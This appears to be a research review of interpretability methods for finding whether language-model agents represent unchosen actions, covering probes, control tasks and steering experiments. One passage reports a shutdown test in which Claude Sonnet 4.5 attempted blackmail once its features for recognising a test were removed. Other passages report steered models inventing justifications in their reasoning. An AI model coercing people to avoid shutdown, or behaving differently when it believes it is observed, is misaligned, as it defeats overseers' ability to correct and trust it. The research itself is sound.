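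Maar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, finding planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Steering the model at the end of a couplet's first line changed both the rhyme word in the second line and the words leading up to it. To test whether those words prepare for the rhyme, they removed the first line and had the model fill in the last word of the second. If the model produces the same word with no line to rhyme with, the rest of the second line must lead to it.

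One argument that a model plans its rhymes is that an intervention couldn't change the rhyme predictably if no plan existed at the place of the intervention. This seems too strong, since a model might follow an inserted plan without forming one on its own.

Jacopin looked for a plan in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find one at the line break. In position tests on seven combinations of model and feature-finding tool, steering worked only at the last token before the rhyme word, or in one case one token earlier. When he injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. A researcher studying an agent could easily mistake a strong effect on the next word for an effect on the plan.

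Jacopin's method found features by the words they promote, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form. He therefore also replaced all activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The result is hard to reconcile with a plan stored mainly at that position in these small models. It doesn't contradict the findings for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin calls it a limit on where those findings apply.

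Most of these follow-ups test whether a model prepares the ending it will write. A model could do that without representing a second ending, so even the positive results add little to the evidence from "rabbit" and "habit" on unchosen continuations.

### Words a model could say but doesn't

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers a more general way to look for unspoken candidates. Its Jacobian lens ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly a model's activations incline it to say each word, now or later. To build the lens, the researchers measured how small changes in each layer's activations affect the model's later outputs, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. They then applied the lens to new activations, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

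In one example, the first line of a couplet was "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. The model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed from "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen saw little of this adjustment in smaller models. This is a single example, though, and it again concerns the ending the model was going to use.

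Several candidates sometimes appear together. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the lens ranked the possible answers in much the same order as the model's output probabilities did. But they took this reading immediately before the answer, so it may show little more than the next-token distribution.

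Another of their experiments suggests that the numbers around forty may not be rival answers. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the model read a list of related words, nearly all 80 words in the family appeared after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across all layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a crowd of related words often represents their shared category. So 39, 41 and 43 may together mean "about forty". Similarly, "rabbit" and "habit" could together represent the sound they share.

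One experiment counts against the idea that models keep their alternatives in this form. Researchers gave the model a prompt that described its earlier choices between A and B and whether the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to either repeat its choice or switch. Both strategies were in the prompt, but only the one the model went on to follow appeared strongly in the lens. However, the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, when the competition between the strategies may already have ended, as it had by the last tick in Sokoban.

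The lens also captures only part of what the activations contain. The words it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and it only handles words that are single tokens. An alternative that doesn't appear in the lens may therefore still be represented in the activations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, accepts the paper's main claims and calls the lens useful but limited.

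The most suggestive case comes from a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Just before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but it didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. If those words represented an option open to the model, then its activations represented an action it didn't choose.

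But words like "leverage" might just describe the situation, since anyone summarising these emails would probably think of blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues removed different words, including "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model recognised the scenario as a test. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, which shows that recognising the test had helped to prevent it. To find out whether "leverage" represented the model's own option to blackmail, researchers would have to remove that word as well and see whether the model made fewer than 13 attempts.

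## Checking that a probe has not worked the answer out for itself

Suppose the prompt for a language-model agent describes a left corridor that leads to a kitchen and a right corridor that leads to a cellar. The agent goes left, and a probe on its activations correctly outputs "cellar" as the end of the right corridor. The agent may have worked out where a right turn would lead, or the probe may only have picked up the word "cellar" from the prompt. Similarly, a probe on a second model that had read Llama's text could largely predict how Llama's answers would end.

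The probe could also reach the answer by elimination. Activations recorded just before an agent acts usually reveal which action it is about to take. If the probe can read "kitchen" as the agent's destination, and its training data always had two rooms, it can output the other room without any information about the right-hand corridor. This is a particular risk with unchosen actions, because they are whatever remains once the choice is known, and most experiments offer only two or three options.

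### Random labels

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes partly because a probe might solve the puzzle itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to read each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as "noun" and "adjective". They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

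| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones selectivity. The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorised nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a complex probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

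For an agent in a maze, a tester could assign each room name a random destination. If the probe learns these destinations about as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones doesn't show that the agent represents where the corridors lead.

The random labels should also preserve any shortcut the tester suspects. Routes close off as an agent moves through a maze, so a probe for "can the agent still reach the exit?" might only detect how many steps the agent has taken. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling the real labels among activations from the same position in the reasoning. A probe that had learned only the position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. The probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other,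 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Control tasks can mislead in both directions. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make the method look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested it was selective. The paper suggests that activations may contain the information needed to recover random labels. For instance, if they identify the word, they contain everything that determines its tag.

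A more serious limitation for studying unchosen actions is that a probe can be highly selective even when the agent has not worked out where an action leads. If the prompt says that the right-hand corridor leads to the cellar, a simple linear probe can copy that fact and still fail on randomly assigned destinations, which makes it look selective.

### How much the text alone reveals

To detect leakage from the prompt, a tester can train a predictor on the text alone and see how well it does. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor and the best score anyone could reach from the full input the ceiling. The probe's result is then

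(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

which is 0 for a probe that only matches the floor and 1 for one that reaches the ceiling.

One of Garg's cases is a network trained on move lists from Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Researchers had used probes to argue that the network represents the board. Garg set a floor by predicting the state of a square from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips, which was 80% accurate. The linear probe for "black, white or empty" reached only 74%, so its result is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3. A probe for "own disc, opponent's disc or empty" reached 99% against a floor of 81%. The network does represent the effect of flips, but the black-and-white probe was not evidence of this.

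A score below the floor doesn't show that the activations lack the information either. Suppose the text determines where the right-hand corridor leads in 80% of mazes, and the agent's activations encode the answer only in the other 20%. If there are two possible destinations and a predictor guesses at random in the remaining mazes, it will be right 90% of the time using the text and 60% using the activations. The activations score 30 points below the floor, even though they contain exactly the information missing from the text.

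Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. In the example, the combined probe could reach 100%, and the extra 10 points would measure what the activations add to the baseline. With this method, they found that part-of-speech information not contained in the word itself lasts into much deeper layers of a language model than earlier comparisons had suggested.

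Another baseline is a network with random weights, which passes on some information about the text without having learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on false findings of this kind, recommends running the same analysis on such a network and reports that the comparison removes some false probing results and shrinks others considerably. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained upper layers with an untrained network, their linear probe still identified the part of speech 96.3% of the time.

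### Information that the model has no use for

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not need the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still distinguished past from present tense in these networks' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as in networks trained on mixed tenses.

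Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. In an artificial task, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings the network read. The letter had nothing to do with the correct answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network keep irrelevant information.

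In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But when they removed this information from the final layer, BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property harmed the model's predictions.

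However, their removal method was fairly destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six removals. For detailed part-of-speech tags, the original method reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 5%. With a more precise method, removing the tags reduced accuracy to 65%, while random removal had almost no effect. This objection applies less to the result for phrase beginnings, because excessive damage would have lowered accuracy, which did not fall. BERT may still have used that information in an earlier layer.

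### A target printed in the prompt

Sion ran into several of these problems one after another while looking for representations of unchosen actions in Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google. The study is a single-author preprint from November 2026, and its experiments cost about $4 in computing.

Gemma received a list of rules describing a small graph. In a made-up example, action A leads to state K, K leads to M, and so on until the branch ends at a reward. Action B starts a separate branch with a different reward. Gemma had to answer "A" or "B", and Sion recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. A separate program traced both branches to find the correct choice and the states along the way.

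Sion first checked that the model could do the task, because a failed probe means little if the model chooses at random. Three other models chose correctly only 55% to 61% of the time with two-step branches, and Sion rejected them. Gemma chose correctly in all 60 cases with two-step branches and in 48 of 60 with four-step branches.

The original plan was to probe for the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, this state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, because an agent that chooses well rejects the smaller reward. A probe could therefore find the target just by comparing numbers. Sion instead chose the second state on the unchosen branch of a four-step graph as the target. This state is further from any printed clue, although a program with access to the rules could still find it by starting at the smallest reward and working backward.

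For the main test, Sion made pairs of graphs that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action. The probe chose among six states, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Independent guesses would both be right 1/36 of the time (about 0.028). Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance, then opened the test data once.

The probe was right on both graphs in 2.0% of 293 pairs. A predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without following any path, scored 19.5%. A copy of the probe trained on shuffled targets also scored 2.0%. The probe had already done badly on the development data, but Sion kept to the plan rather than adjusting it to get a better result.

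### A probe that could not read labels

To check whether this failure meant that Gemma did not represent the unchosen branch, Sion tested whether the probe could identify the first state on the chosen branch. This label appeared in the prompt next to the chosen action, but the probe still identified it no better than chance.

The fault lay in how the probe compared the activations with the candidates. It gave each candidate state c the score

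s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c),

where z is the model's activations before the answer, e(c) is a vector for the candidate's label, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The candidate with the highest score wins. For e(c), Sion had used the vector that Gemma assigns to a label before reading any context. The labels were arbitrary strings, so these vectors had no connection to the graph.

Simpler probes could read the model's choice from the activations with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. The negative result therefore occurred because the more complex probe could not match activations to labels, and it was not evidence about the unchosen branch.

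### Finding the answer by elimination

Sion then replaced the context-free vectors with the activations that Gemma computes when it processes each label in the prompt. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen branch about 96% of the time. For the unchosen state, it was right in both graphs of a pair 68.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original probe, though this was on development data.

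The probe could have scored well by elimination, because each graph had only two states at the second level, one on each branch. Sion built a control that predicted the chosen state and then selected the other one, and it scored 0.818. The probe might instead have read the unchosen state directly. Its score is compatible with either method, and more data would not help, because both give the same answer in every graph.

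The label vectors also leaked information. Gemma may read rules that show which branch a label belongs to before it reads the label. In some settings, a control given only the chosen letter and the label vectors identified the first chosen state perfectly.

One early control had the same number of parameters as the probe and scored only 0.403 on the unchosen state, while a simpler linear control scored 0.571. Compared with either of these weak controls, the probe's 0.688 would have looked like evidence that it had read the unchosen branch. Sion had prepared another preregistered test but cancelled it after finding the elimination problem.

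### Paired worlds

To repair the experiment, Sion needed a target that did not follow from the chosen branch. In the maze example, the right-hand corridor could end in a red door and a blue door. In one maze the red door leads to food and the blue door to a dead end, and in its twin the blue door leads to food and the red door to a dead end. The left-hand corridor, which the agent always prefers, is the same in both mazes, so knowing everything about it gives no clue about which door leads to food.

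Sion's graphs have the same structure, with two possible continuations on each branch. Swapping the starting labels in two of the rules changes which continuation of the unchosen branch reaches the reward. In an early version, the answer could still be found by counting how often each label appeared in the prompt. Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

In what Sion calls the late condition, the changed rules come after the point where the probe takes its two label vectors. Gemma reads from left to right, so it computes these vectors before it reaches anything that differs. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found the vectors identical down to the last bit. This sets a limit on any decoder that receives only the agent's choice, the two candidates and their vectors:

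1. Its input is the same in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both.
2. The correct answers differ, so it is right in at most one of the two, and its accuracy over all pairs cannot exceed 0.5.

A decoder that guesses at random does no better. If it outputs "red" with probability q in both mazes, it is right with probability q in one and 1 − q in the other, so its average accuracy is still 0.5.

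The probe also receives Gemma's activations from the end of the prompt, after the changed rules. If its accuracy is reliably above 0.5, the extra information must come from those activations. This would be much better evidence than the 0.688, but it wouldn't show that Gemma had followed the unchosen branch forward. The activations might encode the changed rules as text, or Gemma might have worked backward from the reward.

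### What counts as chance for a pair

Sion had planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. Two guesses that are each right half the time will both be right a quarter of the time if they are independent, but a probe's two answers may not be.

For example, a probe might always predict whichever door appears last in the rules. Swapping the doors changes which one appears last, so the probe gives opposite predictions in the two mazes. If the order of the rules is random, its predictions are both right in half the pairs and both wrong in the other half.

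| How an uninformed probe answers | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in each world | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The same in both worlds | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Opposite in the two worlds | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A probe with no information about where the food is can therefore have up to a 0.50 chance of getting both right. Sion simulated uninformed probes that always gave opposite answers, and all of them passed the planned test.

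Accuracy per world is 50% in every row, so Sion switched to that measure before recording the new data. Graphs made from the same base graph form a family, and their results are not independent either, so the revised test treats each family as a single observation. It subtracts 0.5 from each family's average accuracy, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the one observed. In simulations, uninformed probes passed this test 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, in line with the intended 2.5%.

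### The result

On the first 2,000 graphs, the probe's accuracy for the unchosen continuation was 0.479. But it correctly identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, only 40% of the time. Sion had required 80% in advance and therefore treated the 0.479 as inconclusive. Part of the problem was that Sion had chosen the layer where the probe best predicted the unchosen continuation. Those scores were near chance, so the choice of layer was almost random.

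Sion then added 3,000 graphs, chose the layer by how well the probe named the first chosen state, and tested on new families.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of twelve | 0.886 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 |
| Continuation of the unchosen branch, changed rules after the labels | 0.521 |
| Continuation of the unchosen branch, changed rules before the labels | 0.703 |

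The first two rows are positive controls, and the probe passed both. The 0.521 comes from 141 families and has a p-value of 0.18, meaning an uninformed probe would do at least this well about 18% of the time. So Sion did not detect the unchosen continuation in the late condition.

The score of 0.703 is harder to interpret because, when the changed rules come before the labels, the label vectors can differ between the two worlds and the limit of 0.5 no longer applies. The vectors alone don't seem to explain the score, since a decoder that received only them scored 0.445. The best control without the full activations from the end of the prompt scored 0.517, so the probe seems to have needed both the vectors and those activations. However, Sion ran these comparisons after seeing the result and trained the controls on a mixture of graph types, which may have weakened them.

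### How far the null result reaches

If the probe reads the unchosen continuation correctly in a fraction f of worlds and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is 0.5 + f/2. The measured accuracy of 0.521 puts f at roughly 4%, and the top of the reported 95% interval, 0.557, puts it at roughly 11%. This probe, applied to one layer at the last token before the answer, therefore recovers the unchosen continuation in only a small share of worlds. A different probe might do better, and so might the same probe on activations from the changed rules themselves.

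The positive controls are also easier than the late condition. A probe can identify the first state on the chosen branch by combining the agent's choice with the label vectors. The 0.756 score includes graphs in which those vectors differ, so they may have contributed to it. A fair comparison would use pairs that differ only in the chosen branch and have identical label vectors. Only 26 families met this condition, and the probe scored 0.712 on them. This suggests that the chosen branch is easier to read from Gemma than the unchosen one, but Sion selected this small group after the planned analysis.

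There is also little reason for Gemma to retain the target. Choosing between A and B requires the reward on each branch, and swapping the two continuations doesn't change those rewards. A model could compare them without keeping a record of which state led to the smaller one. In the earlier graphs, Sion's simpler probes read the difference between the two rewards fairly well, scoring about 0.93. Gemma might therefore represent how good the unchosen action is without representing its route, the reverse of what researchers found in the Sokoban network.

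Sion did not run a preregistered test of the repaired design. Such a test, with 600 new families, would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. The null result is therefore exploratory, and it comes from one model on one kind of puzzle. It is only weak evidence that language models don't represent their unchosen actions, but the faults found during the study apply to almost any attempt to look for such representations.

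### A checklist for testers

1. Competence: does the agent choose well above chance on this task? If the analysis keeps only its correct choices, the result applies only to those. Sion had to exclude about 27% of the graphs in the final experiment.
2. Leakage: how well can a predictor do from the text and the chosen action alone? The probe has to add something to that score, and beating random guessing isn't enough.
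3. Elimination: how many candidates remain once the chosen branch is known? If only one remains, the task needs pairs in which the unchosen branch changes and everything about the chosen branch stays the same.
4. Positive control: can the same probe, at the same layer and position, find something of similar difficulty that is known to be there? The required score should be fixed before the test.
5. Held-out families: are all variants of one graph or prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data? Otherwise the probe can recognise a graph it has already seen. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to sentences built from the same template and also keeps both members of each counterfactual pair together.
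6. Correct null: how often do simulated probes with no information pass the statistical test? The simulations should include probes whose answers depend on one another within a pair.

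## Testing whether the represented options affect what an agent does

Sion's model read one puzzle and answered "A" or "B", whereas an agent in an environment has to choose again after every step. Researchers can compare what they read from the agent's activations with what it does next, then change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They have mostly done this with language models that navigate grids drawn in text or decide whether to use a tool.

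### Reading an agent's coming moves

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. On each turn, the model receives the whole grid as text, reasons in writing, and outputs up, down, left or right. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after the reasoning.

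One probe takes these activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square is open or holds a wall, the goal or the agent. Before the reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of squares, while a linear probe never got above 39%. The decoded maps are blurry, and the probe tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal, though its best guess at the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning.

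Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best move on each decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one, and they conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map. The evidence is mixed, because the agent's moves overall fit the real grid (87%) better than the decoded one (82.5%). If the agent acted on the decoded map, one would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they had to reduce an imprecise location to a single square.

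Another probe predicts the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the agent's reasoning, and 41.5% using activations from before it. Accuracy fell steeply for longer plans. The best probe for the first five moves, which used activations from before the reasoning, got all five right 7.3% of the time.

The activations clearly contain the agent's next move, but they may not contain a plan of five moves. Random guessing would get all five moves right only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 7.3% here, but a probe could do about this well without reading a plan because agents in a grid often keep going straight. If this agent did so 65% of the time (a made-up figure), a probe that read only the first move and repeated it would get all five right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7% of the time.

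Like the Sokoban probes, this probe is trained on the moves the agent went on to make, so even a perfect version would reveal little about rejected moves. Its probabilities don't solve this, because when it gives "right" 0.6 and "up" 0.3, the 0.3 may reflect only uncertainty in its prediction of the next move.

A planning program could label each unchosen move with facts such as whether it hits a wall and how far from the goal it leaves the agent. The map probe comes closer to testing for this information, since the walls determine where every move leads, but a model can represent the map without computing any route through it.

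Arghal and colleagues also tried patching, copying activations from one run into another. They paired grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer, did change it. But that is close to replacing the grid or the answer itself, so it doesn't show which information the choice depends on.

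### Two ways to lose value

An agent can choose badly because it is wrong about its situation or because it acts against the information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to measure these separately. They put the same model in a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal, and collected 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

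The measure starts from regret, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.8 to one state and 0.2 to another. Going left is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and going right is worth the reverse. If the agent goes right, it earns 0.2 on average. It could always earn 1 if it knew the state, so its expected regret is 0.8.

In general, let V(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, let a₀ be the action the agent took, and let E be the average over states, weighted by the agent's belief. The expected regret is

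Δ = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a₀)].

The best single action under the belief has the value maxₐ E[V(s, a)]. Adding and subtracting this term splits the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, a₀)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the action its belief favours. In the example, left earns 0.8 on average and right earns 0.2. The agent went right, so R is 0.6. I is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent would gain by learning the state before choosing. It would earn 1 if it knew the state and at most 0.8 on average if it didn't, so I is 0.2. If the agent had gone left, R would have been 0 and I would still have been 0.2.

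Researchers use R to compare the action an agent took with the best one it could have taken. They can calculate R even for an agent that acts purely from habit, so R doesn't show that the agent made such a comparison itself.

### What changed with reasoning

To apply these formulas, Okcu and colleagues needed the agent's beliefs and values. They read the beliefs with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. They estimated the values with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent prefers from its choices. Their model, fitted to the agent's moves, computes a score for each state from the activations typical of that state. It then uses the softmax formula to convert the scores of the four possible next states into action probabilities.

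They did this once for moves that the model had to make without reasoning, and once for its moves after reasoning.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the probes recover those beliefs less precisely after the agent has reasoned.

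Some of the fall in R could come from the probes. The agent sees the whole grid on every turn, so it should have little uncertainty about its position. Yet the position probe's accuracy on new states fell from 34.8% before the reasoning to 13.1% after it. Suppose that in the example above the probe's reading changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent still goes right. R then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, I rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the regret falls from 0.8 to 0.6. These changes match the pattern in the table, even though the agent's action is the same.

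Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both times, and R still fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But the decoded beliefs became more spread out on these decisions too. A better check would use the true state in place of the decoded belief. This would make I equal 0 and R equal the whole regret, so spread-out decoded beliefs could not lower R.

The value model is another weak point. It predicted only 29.2% of moves from new states before the reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the before and after versions separately, so the values may be on different scales, and doubling every value would double R. The share of regret that R accounts for doesn't depend on the scale. It fell from 69% to 46%, which somewhat supports their conclusion, but the objection about blurry probes applies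 to the share too.

Three decisions provide better evidence of a gap, and this evidence doesn't depend on a value model. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that there was a wall in that direction. However, these are only three cases, and the question may have led the agent to work out something it had not worked out while choosing.

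In one test covering 15 states, the researchers also decoded from the activations whether a wall blocked each neighbouring square, including those the agent did not move to. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. However, all the data come from a single grid, so the probe could have recognised the agent's position and learned which squares have walls beside them.

### The commitment point

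Okcu and colleagues tracked the agent's preference through 1,276 decisions by cutting each piece of reasoning at up to 80 points and forcing the agent to choose an action at each one. The probability of the action the agent finally took averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The median commitment point, after which the preferred action no longer changed, came 49% of the way through.

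Before that point, the preferred action changed six times on average, so many unchosen actions had been the agent's first preference at some stage. This is evidence that the agent's inclination toward them changed, but it doesn't show that the agent had worked out what they would lead to.

In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the agent stated its decision. The commitment point nearly always came before that sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens (a typical piece of reasoning had 1,480). Some of this lead arises because a stated decision counted only if no later sentence named a different action. If an agent wrote "I'll go up" and then checked whether left was any better, its stated decision would be recorded at a later point.

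A default preference can also look like an early decision. With no reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions where it later went right. The corresponding figure for "up" and "down" was 0.14. Decisions to go right also had the earliest commitment points. A tester should measure this default first, and then how much the reasoning adds to it.

The agent doesn't seem to change its preferred action because it finds a mistake about its surroundings. In 46 decisions, the researchers asked the agent about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door at each stage of its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred action coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. None of the questions concerned routes, though, so the agent could still have changed its preferred action after finding that one route was longer than another.

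The rest of the reasoning can still matter after an agent commits to an action. When an action had a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed later 9% of the time.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues first changed the reasoning text to find out what the choice depends on. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action, then forced the agent to choose. Across 396 such pairs, the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the reasoning was cut. The action from the decision that supplied the prompt averaged 0.13 to 0.17.

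This held even when they transplanted only the first 10% of the reasoning. That is surprising, because an action usually had a much lower probability that early in its own reasoning. The pairs may not have been typical. The early reasoning also mostly describes the grid, so the model may have followed a description of the wrong grid without receiving anything like a decision.

A second test added one sentence claiming that the runner-up was the correct move. The model switched to that move in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action only 9.6% of the time.

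These tests show that the text strongly influences the forced choice. They are weaker evidence that the agent compares its options, because a model may simply copy the last answer it reads. A sentence that named the move without giving a reason was enough to influence the choice.

Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers changed them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decisive the agent was.

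| Edit to the last 12 reasoning tokens | Forced choice changes to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Add a vector associated with the intended action | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the activations | 0% |
| Replace all activations at the best layer | 20.8% |

Okcu and colleagues describe this as a difference between what a probe can read and what controls the action. But the two tests don't match closely, because the probe measured how decided the agent was, while the edits were meant to change which action it preferred. An agent can be as decided when it prefers "up" as when it prefers "down". They also had no positive control for the edits, because they had no vector known to steer this model. The failed edits therefore don't show that the agent ignores the information in those activations.

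### A tool call that a probe can predict before the reasoning

Other researchers have changed an agent's decisions by altering its activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool or answers without one. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

A linear probe could predict the decision from activations recorded before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random request that led to a call higher than a random one that did not. The probe became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

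Esakkiraja and colleagues then took the average difference between activations that preceded a call and those that did not, and added a multiple of this vector to the activations. They tested 100 requests in each direction. The table gives the results at the greatest strength.

| Model and test set | Calls that disappeared | New calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
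| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size for an unrelated yes-or-no decision changed none of the decisions. The tool-call vector is therefore unlikely to have worked by disrupting the models in general.

Steering also changed the later reasoning. When it removed Qwen3-4B's calls on When2Call, the model's reasoning grew from 537 to 741 tokens on average. When it added calls, the model often invented support for them. For example, when asked to play a children's song, Qwen3-4B normally explained that its only tool sets the volume, but under steering it produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the 62 new Qwen3-4B calls on When2Call. Their labels matched for 58 calls, and they attributed 53 of them to invented facts or intentions.

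This is good evidence that written reasoning can justify a decision that has another cause. It may overstate how often this happens without steering, because when no available tool fits the request, a justification for a call can hardly avoid including something made up.

### Was the decision already there?

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the models encode a decision before they reason, but the steering experiment can't establish this. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, then added it while the model processed the prompt and throughout the text it generated afterward. The vector may therefore have affected the reasoning or the final answer directly, even if the activations before the reasoning encoded no decision.

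The probe may also have detected information about the request rather than the model's decision. If a user asks for the weather and the only tool sets the volume, anyone can predict from the text that a sensible model won't call that tool. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that a program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as a probe on the model's activations.

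*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite order for models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the model reasoned, a probe was 51% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of situation it faced, but the decision could not yet be detected. By the end of the reasoning, the decision could be detected, and accuracy for the kind of situation had fallen to 34%. If the kind of request nearly determines the right action in a test set, a probe for the kind of request would look like a probe for the action.

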